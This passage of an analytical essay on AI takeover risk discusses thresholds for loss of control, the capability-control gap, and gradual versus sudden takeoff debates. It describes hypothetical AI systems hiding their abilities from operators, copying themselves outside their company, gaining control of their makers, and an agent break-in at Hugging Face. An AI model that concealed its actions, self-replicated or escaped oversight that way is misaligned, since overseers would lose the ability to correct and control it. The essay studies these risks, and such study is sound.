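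People can also keep the right to decide and still lose much of their influence over the decision. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which tends to belong to whoever has the information. A manager who knows less than an adviser will usually accept the advice, and is often right to. Pistillo and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They cite a trial at Anthropic in which people's AI agents were secretly told to favor one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They don't report how often people without such an agent would have chosen it, so the size of the effect is unclear. They also quote Anthropic's warning that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

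### When people say no

On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon said that the largest US bank would not let outside AI agents log in to customers' accounts or act on them. "You don't want rogue agents," he told investors (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The month before, Meta had launched Muse, a personal agent that can connect to its users' financial accounts. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that other large US banks were also restricting agents. JPMorgan was therefore able to refuse access despite a strong commercial push for it.

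JPMorgan's refusal was only partial. It blocks agents that use a customer's own login details, but it still lets customers share their data through approved intermediaries, so an agent may be able to see information about an account it can't log in to. The bank is also adopting its own agents. Derek Waldron, its chief analytics officer, said that in 2026 it would have agents that could run for an hour or two, according to Quartz (2026). Meta is developing a standard way for agents to identify themselves to companies and obtain the customer's permission. If banks accept it, the dispute could end with agents having wider but better-controlled access than before.

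In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital gave AI assistants limited access to customers' accounts. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok could analyze portfolios and place trades, but customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money. An assistant that went wrong might still propose a bad trade, but it couldn't empty the account. Limits like these protect people best if they stay in place even when every trade so far has gone well.

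JPMorgan had an unusually clear reason to refuse access. Much of the convenience would have gone to Meta and its users, while the bank would have faced angry customers and possibly losses if an agent misbehaved. At an AI company, the managers who decide how much access to allow also benefit from faster research, and much of the risk falls on other people. Refusals by banks are therefore good evidence that companies can withhold access, but weaker evidence that AI companies will.

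Anthropic and OpenAI do keep some decisions for people. Neither lets an agent give final approval to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues complain that the companies have not made clear which decisions they will reserve for people however capable AI becomes, and want governments to require companies to report on this. Anthropic has said that it is considering a requirement for human approval of certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but has not said which ones. Such a commitment would be worth more if the company made it before agents became good at those decisions, when it would lose little by keeping them for people.

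Access is harder to withdraw once people have rearranged their work around it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs and workplaces around AI. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring. If a firm hires fewer people to do a job, it will have fewer people who can take the job back, and switching off an agent could mean stopping the work. This is an inference, since the interviews did not test what happens when a company withdraws access.

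The interviews are also a supplier's account of its own customers, which would not include companies that had tried Claude and dropped it. Surveys by security firms may be skewed the other way, because those firms sell more when agents' permissions appear to be out of control. Neither kind of source can establish how often organizations grant access and later take it away.

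## Where would the threshold lie?

Nobody knows which combination of capability and access would let AI systems take over, and the answer changes as society changes. Developers can test whether an AI system can build a better successor or keep itself running without human help, but neither ability would be enough for a takeover. A decisive strategic advantage would be enough, and what Apollo Research calls a "state of vulnerability" would be enough for at least a temporary loss of control. But both concepts describe what an AI system could bring about, so they don't specify which abilities or permissions to look for.

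### The candidates

Several AI companies have set thresholds for AI that does AI research. As Stix and colleagues reported in 2025, Anthropic's threshold was an AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was an AI that had made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other, and neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control.

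Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a more demanding version, in which AI systems do most of the work of proposing, testing and implementing successive improvements, with little human direction. They consider this neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. An AI system could keep improving inside a data center while its owners still controlled the electricity, and a much weaker system could do enormous damage if somebody put it in charge of something dangerous.

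How fast research turns into power also depends on how long it takes to test ideas. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* models a researcher who picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are any good, the chance of picking a good one is

β + (1 − β)r.

When a tenth of the ideas are good, a researcher with β = 0.9 finds good ones 4.8 times as fast as a researcher with β = 0.1. The ratio never exceeds nine, however rare good ideas become. In the paper's simulations, even a researcher who always chose good ideas needed 902 units of time when each test was slow, compared with 9.4 when tests were 100 times as fast. On this model, an AI system that needed new physical technology for a takeover would spend most of its time waiting for experiments.

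The ceiling of nine, though, comes from the model's assumption that intelligence only improves the choice of what to test. A cleverer system might also design more informative tests, run many of them at once, or find a plan that needs no new technology. The paper accepts that the delay is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes a lot of AI research.

An AI system that could copy itself and keep the copies running would be hard to switch off. It would need its own files, computers to run on, and a way to pay for or steal them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that copies also need energy and maintenance, may coordinate badly, and can share the same weaknesses, so the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of danger requires self-replication. The Hugging Face break-in suggests one reason to doubt that it does, since OpenAI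 was already running tens of thousands of agents and they had no need to copy themselves. Self-replication is also not enough on its own, since computer worms have spread across networks since the 1980s without coming close to gaining power over people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of a *decisive strategic advantage* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system has one if its technological and other advantages are great enough for it to achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the system must have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. Suppose an AI system would probably win a conflict with humanity, but people could still defeat it by cutting power to a few data centers in the first hour. It might have a decisive strategic advantage in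 Bostrom's sense but not in the stricter one.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that superintelligence might not bring such an advantage, because rival AI systems that are only slightly less capable could resist, and that there may be no absolute point at which an AI system becomes dominant. An AI system might also become dominant without being superintelligent. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, the AI researcher Kaj Sotala (2018) argues that it would only need the abilities that matter for a takeover, and suggests social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples.

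Sotala also explains why an AI system might act before it had a decisive advantage. Suppose it has a 10% chance of succeeding now and would have a 50% chance next year, but there is a 90% chance that a rival AI will move first and block it. Waiting gives it only a 5% chance overall, so it does better by acting now. The attempt would probably fail, but it could kill many people. Sotala therefore proposes a lower threshold, the *major strategic advantage*, at which an AI system could cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths.

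Society could enter the state of vulnerability, in which only a trigger is missing, long before any AI system had a decisive advantage that let it dominate the world. In that state, people may already have given a capable AI system enough access to cause loss of control, or the system may be able to get that access by exploiting security flaws. Stix and colleagues also count an event as loss of control if people could eventually contain it, but only at great cost.

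| Candidate | What it requires | What a takeover would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Building successors unaided | Research skill, computing power and freedom to experiment | Power outside the laboratory |
| Copying and sustaining itself | Its own files, computers and a way to keep them | A way to overcome human opposition |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A large enough lead over everyone else | Only an attempt to use it |
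| State of vulnerability | Enough capability and access to cause loss of control | A trigger, and possibly much more power |

### Which additions bring them closer

Sienicki and Sienicki describe an AI system along five dimensions. *Capability* is how well it performs the relevant tasks, and *autonomy* is how far it can choose and carry out actions without human intervention. *Access* means the channels through which it can affect the world. *Persistence* is how long its activity continues, and *strategic competence* is its skill at anticipating and adapting to people's responses. "Access" is a little narrower here than in earlier sections, because permission to act without approval falls largely under autonomy.

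| Addition | Dimension it mainly raises | Candidate it mainly brings closer |
|---|---|---|
| A better model or harness | Capability | Building successors |
| Permission to act without approval | Autonomy | Building successors unaided |
| Accounts, money and computing power | Access | Sustaining itself |
| Long-term memory and scheduled runs | Persistence | Sustaining itself |
| Skill at planning against opponents | Strategic competence | Decisive strategic advantage |

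Any of these additions can also move society toward a state of vulnerability. Companies have obvious commercial reasons to make most of them. Few customers ask for an AI that is good at outwitting opponents, but training for negotiation or security testing might produce one.

A system doesn't need to score high on every dimension to be dangerous. One brief action can have permanent effects, so a system might be dangerous with almost no persistence. Enough access can make up for a lack of nearly everything else. Sotala gives the example of a person of ordinary intelligence who could start a world war because they are authorized to control a nuclear power's arsenal. This is why Sienicki and Sienicki reject scoring each dimension from 0 to 1 and multiplying the scores, which would rate any system with a single zero as harmless.

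They suggest a curve that allows the dimensions to interact:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), where u = b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ.

Each z is the level of one dimension, each bᵢ is the weight of that dimension alone, and each bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having two dimensions together. The paper gives no values for the weights. To see how the curve behaves, suppose that b₀ is −6, each dimension adds 1 to u when it is fully present, and each pair of fully present dimensions adds another 0.5.

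| Dimensions fully present | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.98 |

Adding a fourth dimension raises the score by three times as much as the first three did together, even though the formula treats all five alike. The curve is smooth, so if the dimensions rise gradually, the score never jumps. The weights are invented and the score isn't a probability. The example shows only that a score can rise steeply without there being an exact threshold.

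### A threshold that moves

The level at which an AI system becomes dangerous depends on how well the rest of the world can resist it. Pivocajs, Leo and Pablo (2020) note in a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Sotala similarly notes that the skill an attacker needs to use biological weapons depends on how good the world's defenses are.

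The threshold can also fall. Suppose an AI system runs a country's power grid. In the first year, engineers can still run the grid by hand, so switching the AI off would mean a stressful afternoon for them. Ten years later, the grid company has stopped training people to do this, and switching the AI off would cause weeks of blackouts. The model and its permissions are the same, but people now depend on it much more, so they would be in far more trouble if it malfunctioned or stopped cooperating.

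An AI's influence can grow in the same way without new permissions. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, and no manager wants to risk their job by going against it. A list of its permissions would include only writing reports.

Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can prevent the *capability-control gap*:

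G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The gap widens if AI improves faster than control does, or if control gets worse while AI stays the same. They stress that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so the formula can't be used to calculate how close the danger is. A widening gap doesn't prove that controls have become inadequate, because they may have been stronger than necessary to begin with.

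Better defenses raise the threshold. People can keep backup crews trained, fix security flaws before an AI system finds them, and require approval for important steps. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* tested the effect of approvals in its simulations. In a digital setting without approvals, the researcher with β = 0.9 finished 8.6 times as fast as the one with β = 0.1. When ten of the steps required a slow authorization, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because both had to wait for the same approvals. This result assumes that neither researcher can bypass the approvals.

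Because the threshold moves in both directions, an AI system can cross it and later fall below it again. A war might leave a society vulnerable for six months, until it repairs its infrastructure. The result of a safety test therefore depends partly on the state of the world at the time, and can go out of date even if the AI doesn't change. Kasirzadeh likewise recommends regularly updating any critical threshold for the social harms of AI, but doesn't propose where to put one.

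### Heaps and thresholds

The *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap, shows why the lack of an exact line proves very little. Ten thousand grains of sand can make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But if it never does, the single grain left after 9,999 removals would still be a heap.

A similar argument seems to show that AI can't become dangerous by accumulation. An assistant that only answers simple questions can't take over the world, and one more tool or permission never makes the difference between a system that can't and one that can. So no number of them would be enough. The same reasoning works in reverse. If we start with an AI system that controls every army and power grid and remove one permission at a time, we must conclude that the simple assistant could take over too.

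Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Some think a heap begins at an exact number of grains that nobody can know. Others think "this is a heap" can be partly true. Hardly anyone concludes that ten thousand grains and one grain are the same.

If each of 100 additions to an AI's capabilities or access raises the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed by one percentage point, no single addition looks decisive, but together they raise that chance from 0 to 100%. It is therefore a mistake to treat each small increase as zero.

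A single addition can sometimes raise the risk noticeably. For example, once an assistant that already reads private files and strangers' messages can also send email, a malicious message could trick it into leaking those files. A gradual route to takeover could still include several sharp steps like this one.

The terms for the outcome are also vague. Sotala counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills at least ten million people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, about 80 times as many people, and reserves "existential" for harm from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Two researchers could therefore agree about an AI system's abilities and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

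No exact speed separates safe driving from dangerous driving, but speed limits still save lives. An AI company could similarly choose a level of capability and access that leaves a wide safety margin and refuse to go beyond it. To choose well, the company would need a rough idea of where the danger begins. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues made it a research priority to find the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

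### Gradual growth, sudden takeover

The speed at which AI improves is a separate question from the speed at which it takes control. Known scenarios cover all four combinations.

| | Gradual takeover | Sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual growth in capability | Christiano's slow decline; Sotala's "gradual takeover" | Christiano's chain of automation failures; Kokotajlo's soft takeoff |
| Sudden growth in capability | Critch's "Flash Economy" | The classic AI takeover |

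In Sotala's summary of the classic scenario, an AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, rapidly improves itself and escapes onto the internet. It then gathers resources in secret and attacks. In Sotala's gradual takeover, companies and governments hand one function after another to AI systems, until the systems make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but by then they have built too much around the systems, which are profitable and good at giving people what they want.

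Sudden growth in AI capabilities can also lead to a gradual takeover. In "Flash Economy", a scenario by the researcher Andrew Critch, several AI systems become superintelligent within a few months and take over whole industries. At first many people enjoy free housing and food. By the second year people depend on the systems too much to resist them, and the systems slowly use up resources that humans need to survive.

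The accumulation argument is mainly about gradual growth that ends in a sudden takeover, much as generals can use an army built over decades to seize a capital in one night. In Christiano's chain of automation failures, too, AI systems cooperate until society depends on them and then stop cooperating. The Hugging Face break-in followed a similar pattern on a small scale, though without a long-term plan. Agents exchanged messages for two months before an attack that spread within hours.

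Gradual growth can also give one AI system a lead over the rest. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a shorter lead is enough to dominate when technology advances faster. If a 30-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, three years might be enough when progress is 10 times as fast, and four months when it is 100 times as fast.

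Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. Faster progress also shortens the lead. If a company is a year ahead and shared discoveries make everyone ten times as fast, its rivals can reach its present position in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the company would have to discover far more than its rivals and keep much of it secret. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible if one company did about 30% of the important research.

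"Gradual" in the table means without a jump, but gradual growth can still be fast. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI improves continuously but quickly, and people hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants with nearly human abilities. A takeover can also combine slow and fast routes. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) notes that an AI system that had gradually gained a great deal of power might then find a way to make itself far more powerful.

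### Does vulnerability make loss of control likely?

Stix and colleagues argue that once society reaches a state of vulnerability, most paths eventually lead to loss of control, because a vulnerable society stays safe only if a trigger never arrives. Even if researchers solved misalignment, systems could still malfunction, and nobody can prove in advance that a complex system never will. Every change in an AI system's abilities or access also changes the risk, so they conclude that every deployment without a guarantee of safety is a gamble.

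Small risks do add up. If the chance of losing control is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A constant risk of 1% a year gives a cumulative risk of 63% over a century and more than 99% over 500 years. Stix and colleagues don't estimate any yearly risk, so the 1% is only an illustration. The cumulative risk depends heavily on whether the yearly risk stays constant.

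| Yearly risk | Total over 100 years | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a hundredth of its value each year | 47% | 63% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a tenth of its value each year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | 100% |

If every yearly risk is below 100% and all of them add up to a finite number, the total probability of losing control stays below 100% forever. If they add up to infinity, loss of control is certain eventually, but it may take an extremely long time. In the table's last row, the total probability takes roughly 10^30 years to reach 50%, far longer than the universe has existed.

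The risk could also rise over time. If it started at 0.01% a year and doubled every ten years, the total over a century would be 65%, slightly more than with a constant 1% a year. Stix and colleagues expect AI systems to gain both capability and access, which could raise the risk, while better monitoring and security would lower it. Their argument doesn't establish which effect would be stronger.

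The calculation also assumes that we know the yearly risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero, because the safeguards work, and a 50% chance that it is 2% a year. The average for the first year is still 1%, but the total over a century is 43% instead of 63%. Each safe year would be slight evidence that the safeguards work.

A more basic problem is that a malfunction need not lead to loss of control. Stix and colleagues illustrate malfunctions with older OpenAI models that, when asked about one rare string of letters, explained the word "distribute" instead, which was odd but harmless. If vulnerable AI systems had a thousand malfunctions a year and one in 100,000 led to loss of control, the yearly risk would be about 1%. If one in ten million did, the risk would be about 0.01% a year and only about 1% over a century. Some malfunction will very likely occur, but we can infer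 little from this about how often malfunctions would be disastrous.

The argument therefore supports the conclusion that a vulnerable society can't be sure of staying safe, which is weaker than "highly likely". Stix and colleagues partly allow for this, since they think strong safeguards and constant monitoring could, at least in theory, hold off loss of control indefinitely. Their prediction also includes events that people manage to contain, so a takeover might remain unlikely even if the prediction were right. Because they deliberately leave aside how capabilities combine and where the thresholds lie, we can't tell from their report how close society is to being vulnerable.

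## Why do some expect a sudden jump instead?

Some researchers expect one discovery, or one last missing ability, to take AI from below human level to far above it within months or even days. Tracking tools and permissions would then give little warning, because most of the capability needed for a takeover would arrive at once. Researchers use the term *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about its speed in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano later replaced Hanson as the main defender of the gradual view, with his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds".

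### The missing piece

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that a human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts, with no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew and improved in small steps, yet only humans have gone to the moon. If modest changes to a brain can make that much difference, modest changes to an AI system might too. The decisive change might be adding long-term memory or the ability to keep learning.

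The comparison between AI and our ancestors is admittedly loose. AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so the changes that transformed our ancestors might do much less for AI.

This argument has a lot in common with accumulation, since the other pieces must be in place before the last one can matter, but the two differ on how much the last piece adds. In the experiments described earlier, adding one kind of memory raised an agent's score by at most about 24 points out of 100, which is far less than the difference between a chimpanzee and an astronaut. But those agents only got better notes and records, not a human ability to keep learning, so the experiments don't refute the argument.

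In an essay quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for skills largely unrelated to science, toolmaking or passing on knowledge. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at these things could therefore go unused for a long time. Evolution also acts on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even if their group gains enormously. AI developers, in contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can. They should find such changes early and build weaker versions first, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

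Tom Davidson, who defends the gradual view, tried to find a version of the comparison that would hold up against this reply. In his version, evolution selects for speed and produces cheetahs and falcons. Then, by accident, it produces humans, who are slow but invent cars and rockets. That would be a huge improvement in the trait evolution was selecting for.

Davidson thought he would be two to three times as likely to see evidence like this if a new technique was going to speed up AI progress enormously within a few months. That is a small update, which would, for example, raise the probability of such a technique from 5% to between 10% and 14%. He didn't update further because this is a single hypothetical example and because evolution differs from a research program in important ways.

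*Continuing the takeoffs debate* raises a better objection, that developers can overlook simple changes too. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose a modern AI system's data and training method rather than designing it in detail, and training produces a network they understand poorly. If they train it on whatever is easiest to measure, they may miss simple changes, as evolution did.

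The post gives only a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change, but fairly smooth progress doesn't require that. Developers only need to find most of these changes before they become enormously valuable.

The same post gives a reason why culture might have taken off suddenly even if evolution had favored it all along. Suppose each generation copies a skill correctly with probability p. On average, the skill lasts 1/(1 − p) generations, counting the first, the same formula as for feedback. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the average from 10 generations to 20. A small improvement in copying could therefore make culture much more useful, whatever evolution was selecting for.

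Yudkowsky replied to "Takeoff speeds" line by line (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that weaker versions of a dangerous AI would exist but denied that they would have much effect. He argued that a system with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the impact. For example, the prototypes that the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not airplanes that flew 80% slower. He also couldn't think of an earlier paper that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and launched a currency with a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions.

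His most relevant example concerns concealment. An AI system that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to do nothing suspicious, because it would get caught. A slightly more skilled system that can hide everything can act without getting caught, so a small difference in skill can produce a large difference in behavior.

The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that AI systems won't be this patient, although those agents weren't trying to take over, and a more capable system might be more careful. Still, at least some systems misbehave long before they can do so without being stopped, which gives people a chance to notice.

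### A new kind of algorithm

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI that learns like a brain might work, made a more radical case for a jump. He doesn't think language models will ever lead to superintelligence, and he expects someone to find a different algorithm that does.

Byrnes again draws his evidence from the human brain. The cortex, the outer layer that does most of our thinking, seems to run more or less the same learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to this design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core. In his view, language models lack this core, and developers make up for it with vast amounts of computing power and engineering.

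He expects that once the new algorithm does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research would be enough to reach superintelligence. This would take at most about two years, and possibly just one training run. He thinks training might need a thousandth of the computing power that the largest language models used in 2022.

Byrnes expects so little warning because of how the new algorithm would learn. Language models copy patterns from human writing, so they become useful early. An algorithm that had to work everything out for itself would look unimpressive for a long time, especially next to language models that were already good. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models couldn't, its development would be nearly finished. After that, its developers could run many copies and speed them up.

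People raised several objections in the discussion of his essay.

One critic pointed out that the first version of an algorithm is usually inefficient and might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain does. A company with a big data center could still run it, and the critic expected it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. The company could also combine the new algorithm with a language model, which would make the change more gradual. Byrnes doubted that this would help, arguing that a student who automatically repeats whatever the teacher says learns less than one who stops to ask what it means.

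They also disagreed about Go. Byrnes compared his algorithm to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. The critic estimated that this step takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power, and noted that machines took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses the same history to support the opposite conclusion, noting that within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Both accounts can be true, as with chess, because professionals occupy a narrow band near the top of the human range.

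Another objection was that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm can't be all-or-nothing. A commenter replied by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a finished one part by part may have nothing that works until the last part is in place. That seems right, so the brain's gradual evolution doesn't guarantee gradual progress for people who copy its algorithm.

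Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like programming software. METR's finding that AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's progress counts against that expectation, but it doesn't rule out a better algorithm. But if language models help researchers find one sooner, it will appear in a world that already has very capable AI, and the jump from the best existing systems will be smaller.

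### Progress inside companies

Gradual progress inside a company may look like a sudden jump to outsiders. Suppose the length of task an AI can complete doubles every four months, and the company releases one model a year. Each new model then handles tasks eight times as long as the one before. If research sped up until the length doubled every month, holding a model back for six months would hide a 64-fold increase in task length. Companies can therefore surprise the public more as progress accelerates, without becoming more secretive.

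A company might delay a release because it is worried about safety or wants to keep the advantage for itself. In his 2021 reply, Yudkowsky described how this could go wrong. In his scenario, a company uses an AI system to help build smaller ones, the results improve, and the excited staff give the system ten times as much computing power. They debate whether to tell an outsider and decide not to. The system then learns to hide its abilities and builds an improved copy of itself elsewhere on the internet.

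Christiano now has a similar worry. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes Christiano's scenario in which a large group of agents gains effective control of the company that made them and copies itself outside the company. This could happen before the agents are released, so the public might never have used anything like them.

Hidden progress doesn't require a missing piece or a new algorithm, and it is simpler to remedy because companies can let outsiders in. According to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), METR spent three months inside Anthropic before publishing its assessment in November 2026. Evaluators with such access still can't warn anyone about a discovery that nobody has made yet, and they can publish only what the company allows.

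### How fast a gradual takeoff could be

Davidson's model of takeoff, published in January 2023, predicts rapid progress without a sudden breakthrough in AI technology. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI in the model goes from being able to do 20% of human work, measured by economic value, to all of it in about three years, and superintelligence follows within another year.

The model ranks AI systems by *effective compute*, the computing power used to train them, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson thought AI that could do all human work would probably need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of it, though his range ran from ten to a billion times. Two feedback loops speed up the growth of effective compute. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for bigger training runs, and AI does a growing share of the research on software and chips.

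One of Davidson's rough calculations shows how strong the second loop could be. Suppose 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. By the time AI matches human researchers, the easy ideas have run out and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. But the computers that trained this AI could run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of their capacity. If each copy works as well as a person, together they would finish the next doubling in about two weeks. Davidson gives a rounder figure of about a month.

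The obvious weakness is that 100 million researchers would get in each other's way, or sit waiting for chips and training runs. Economists can describe this with a formula for output Y from two inputs. With equal weights, it is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

L is research labor, K is computing power and equipment, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. Davidson thought the most similar cases in economics suggested a ρ of about −0.5. In this example, L and K both start at 1, and K stays fixed.

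| Increase in research labor | Output if ρ = −0.5 | Output as ρ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 100 million times | 4 times | 10,000 times |

With ρ at −0.5, even unlimited labor could at most quadruple output. Davidson's simulations still produce an explosion of progress under most settings, partly because hardware also improves. Astral Codex Ten found that switching the model to its "conservative" settings removes the explosion.

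The model's dates now look wrong. Davidson guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034, which seemed far too late within months of publication. But the length of takeoff doesn't depend directly on when it begins. Astral Codex Ten compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

### What the two sides really disagree about

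Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on speed. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even the gradual takeoff Christiano expects is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, has become more alarmed since then. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. So he now considers it quite possible that the whole transition will take only months.

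The remaining dispute is over whether systems just short of the threshold will exist for long, whether people will notice them, and whether they will be used much in the economy before a system crosses it.

| | Will they exist for long? | Will people notice? | Will many people use them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2021) | Perhaps only for hours | Developers might, but could misread what they see | No |
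| Byrnes (2025) | Two years at most | Most would see an obscure research project | Hardly |
| Christiano (2018) | Yes, for years | Yes | Yes, enough to transform the economy |
| Davidson (2023) | About three years | Yes | Partly, depending on how fast firms adopt them |

Yudkowsky worries that operators might misread the behavior of an AI system that has begun to work out what they can detect. The system starts to avoid actions they would object to, and they take this as a success.

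Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone, partly because regulation would keep AI out of much of the economy. For example, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval still takes months.

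World output may be a poor way to settle the argument, because AI could progress steadily and still fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. The whole economy grows by 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and more than 400% in the fourth. The AI part's growth rate never rose, but there was no four-year doubling of the whole economy before the first one-year doubling. If the AI part had only doubled every year, the economy would have passed the test easily.

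Wide use of near-threshold AI systems would reveal problems while the systems are still weak, but it is also how they get accounts, budgets and permission to act. A jump in capability could then build on that access, because an agent usually keeps its connections and permissions when a company replaces its model with a better one. After years of careful additions, a new model could have more access than anyone would have granted it from scratch. Someone who expects a jump therefore still has a reason to worry about how much access has built up.

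### The argument in November 2026

On November 27, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence very soon. According to the summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. In the debate, Erdil said 10% to 20% over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

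Erdil traced most of the difference to how far AI could improve itself with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. If better AI used those resources much more efficiently, and this led to still better AI, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Davidson's ρ is meant to measure a similar effect. Erdil didn't think the evidence was strong enough to consider such rapid progress likely.

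Patel recently moved toward Kokotajlo's side. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and now he expects it by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he imagines AI researchers compressing all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. He accepts that today's AI is lopsided, since GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't do his video editor's job. He also answers Cindy Wu's objection that much of the work of building general AI is deciding what to measure. Patel thinks good measures already exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

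A study that Patel paid for also bears on the missing-piece argument. It compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The gains from data came mainly from filtering text better and generating more of it, which is the kind of piecemeal improvement the gradual view predicts. The study covered only public datasets and that first stage, and it can't rule out a design nobody has thought of.

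Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, complains that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether an intelligence explosion is near, and suspects that this is the wrong discussion to have.

Erdil's 20% also doesn't estimate how likely a missing piece is, because the explosion he and Kokotajlo argued about could consist entirely of ordinary improvements, each building on the last, as in Davidson's model. Someone could reject both the chimpanzee comparison and Byrnes's algorithm and still agree with Kokotajlo that superintelligence is probably less than three years away.

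## What evidence would tell the two apart?

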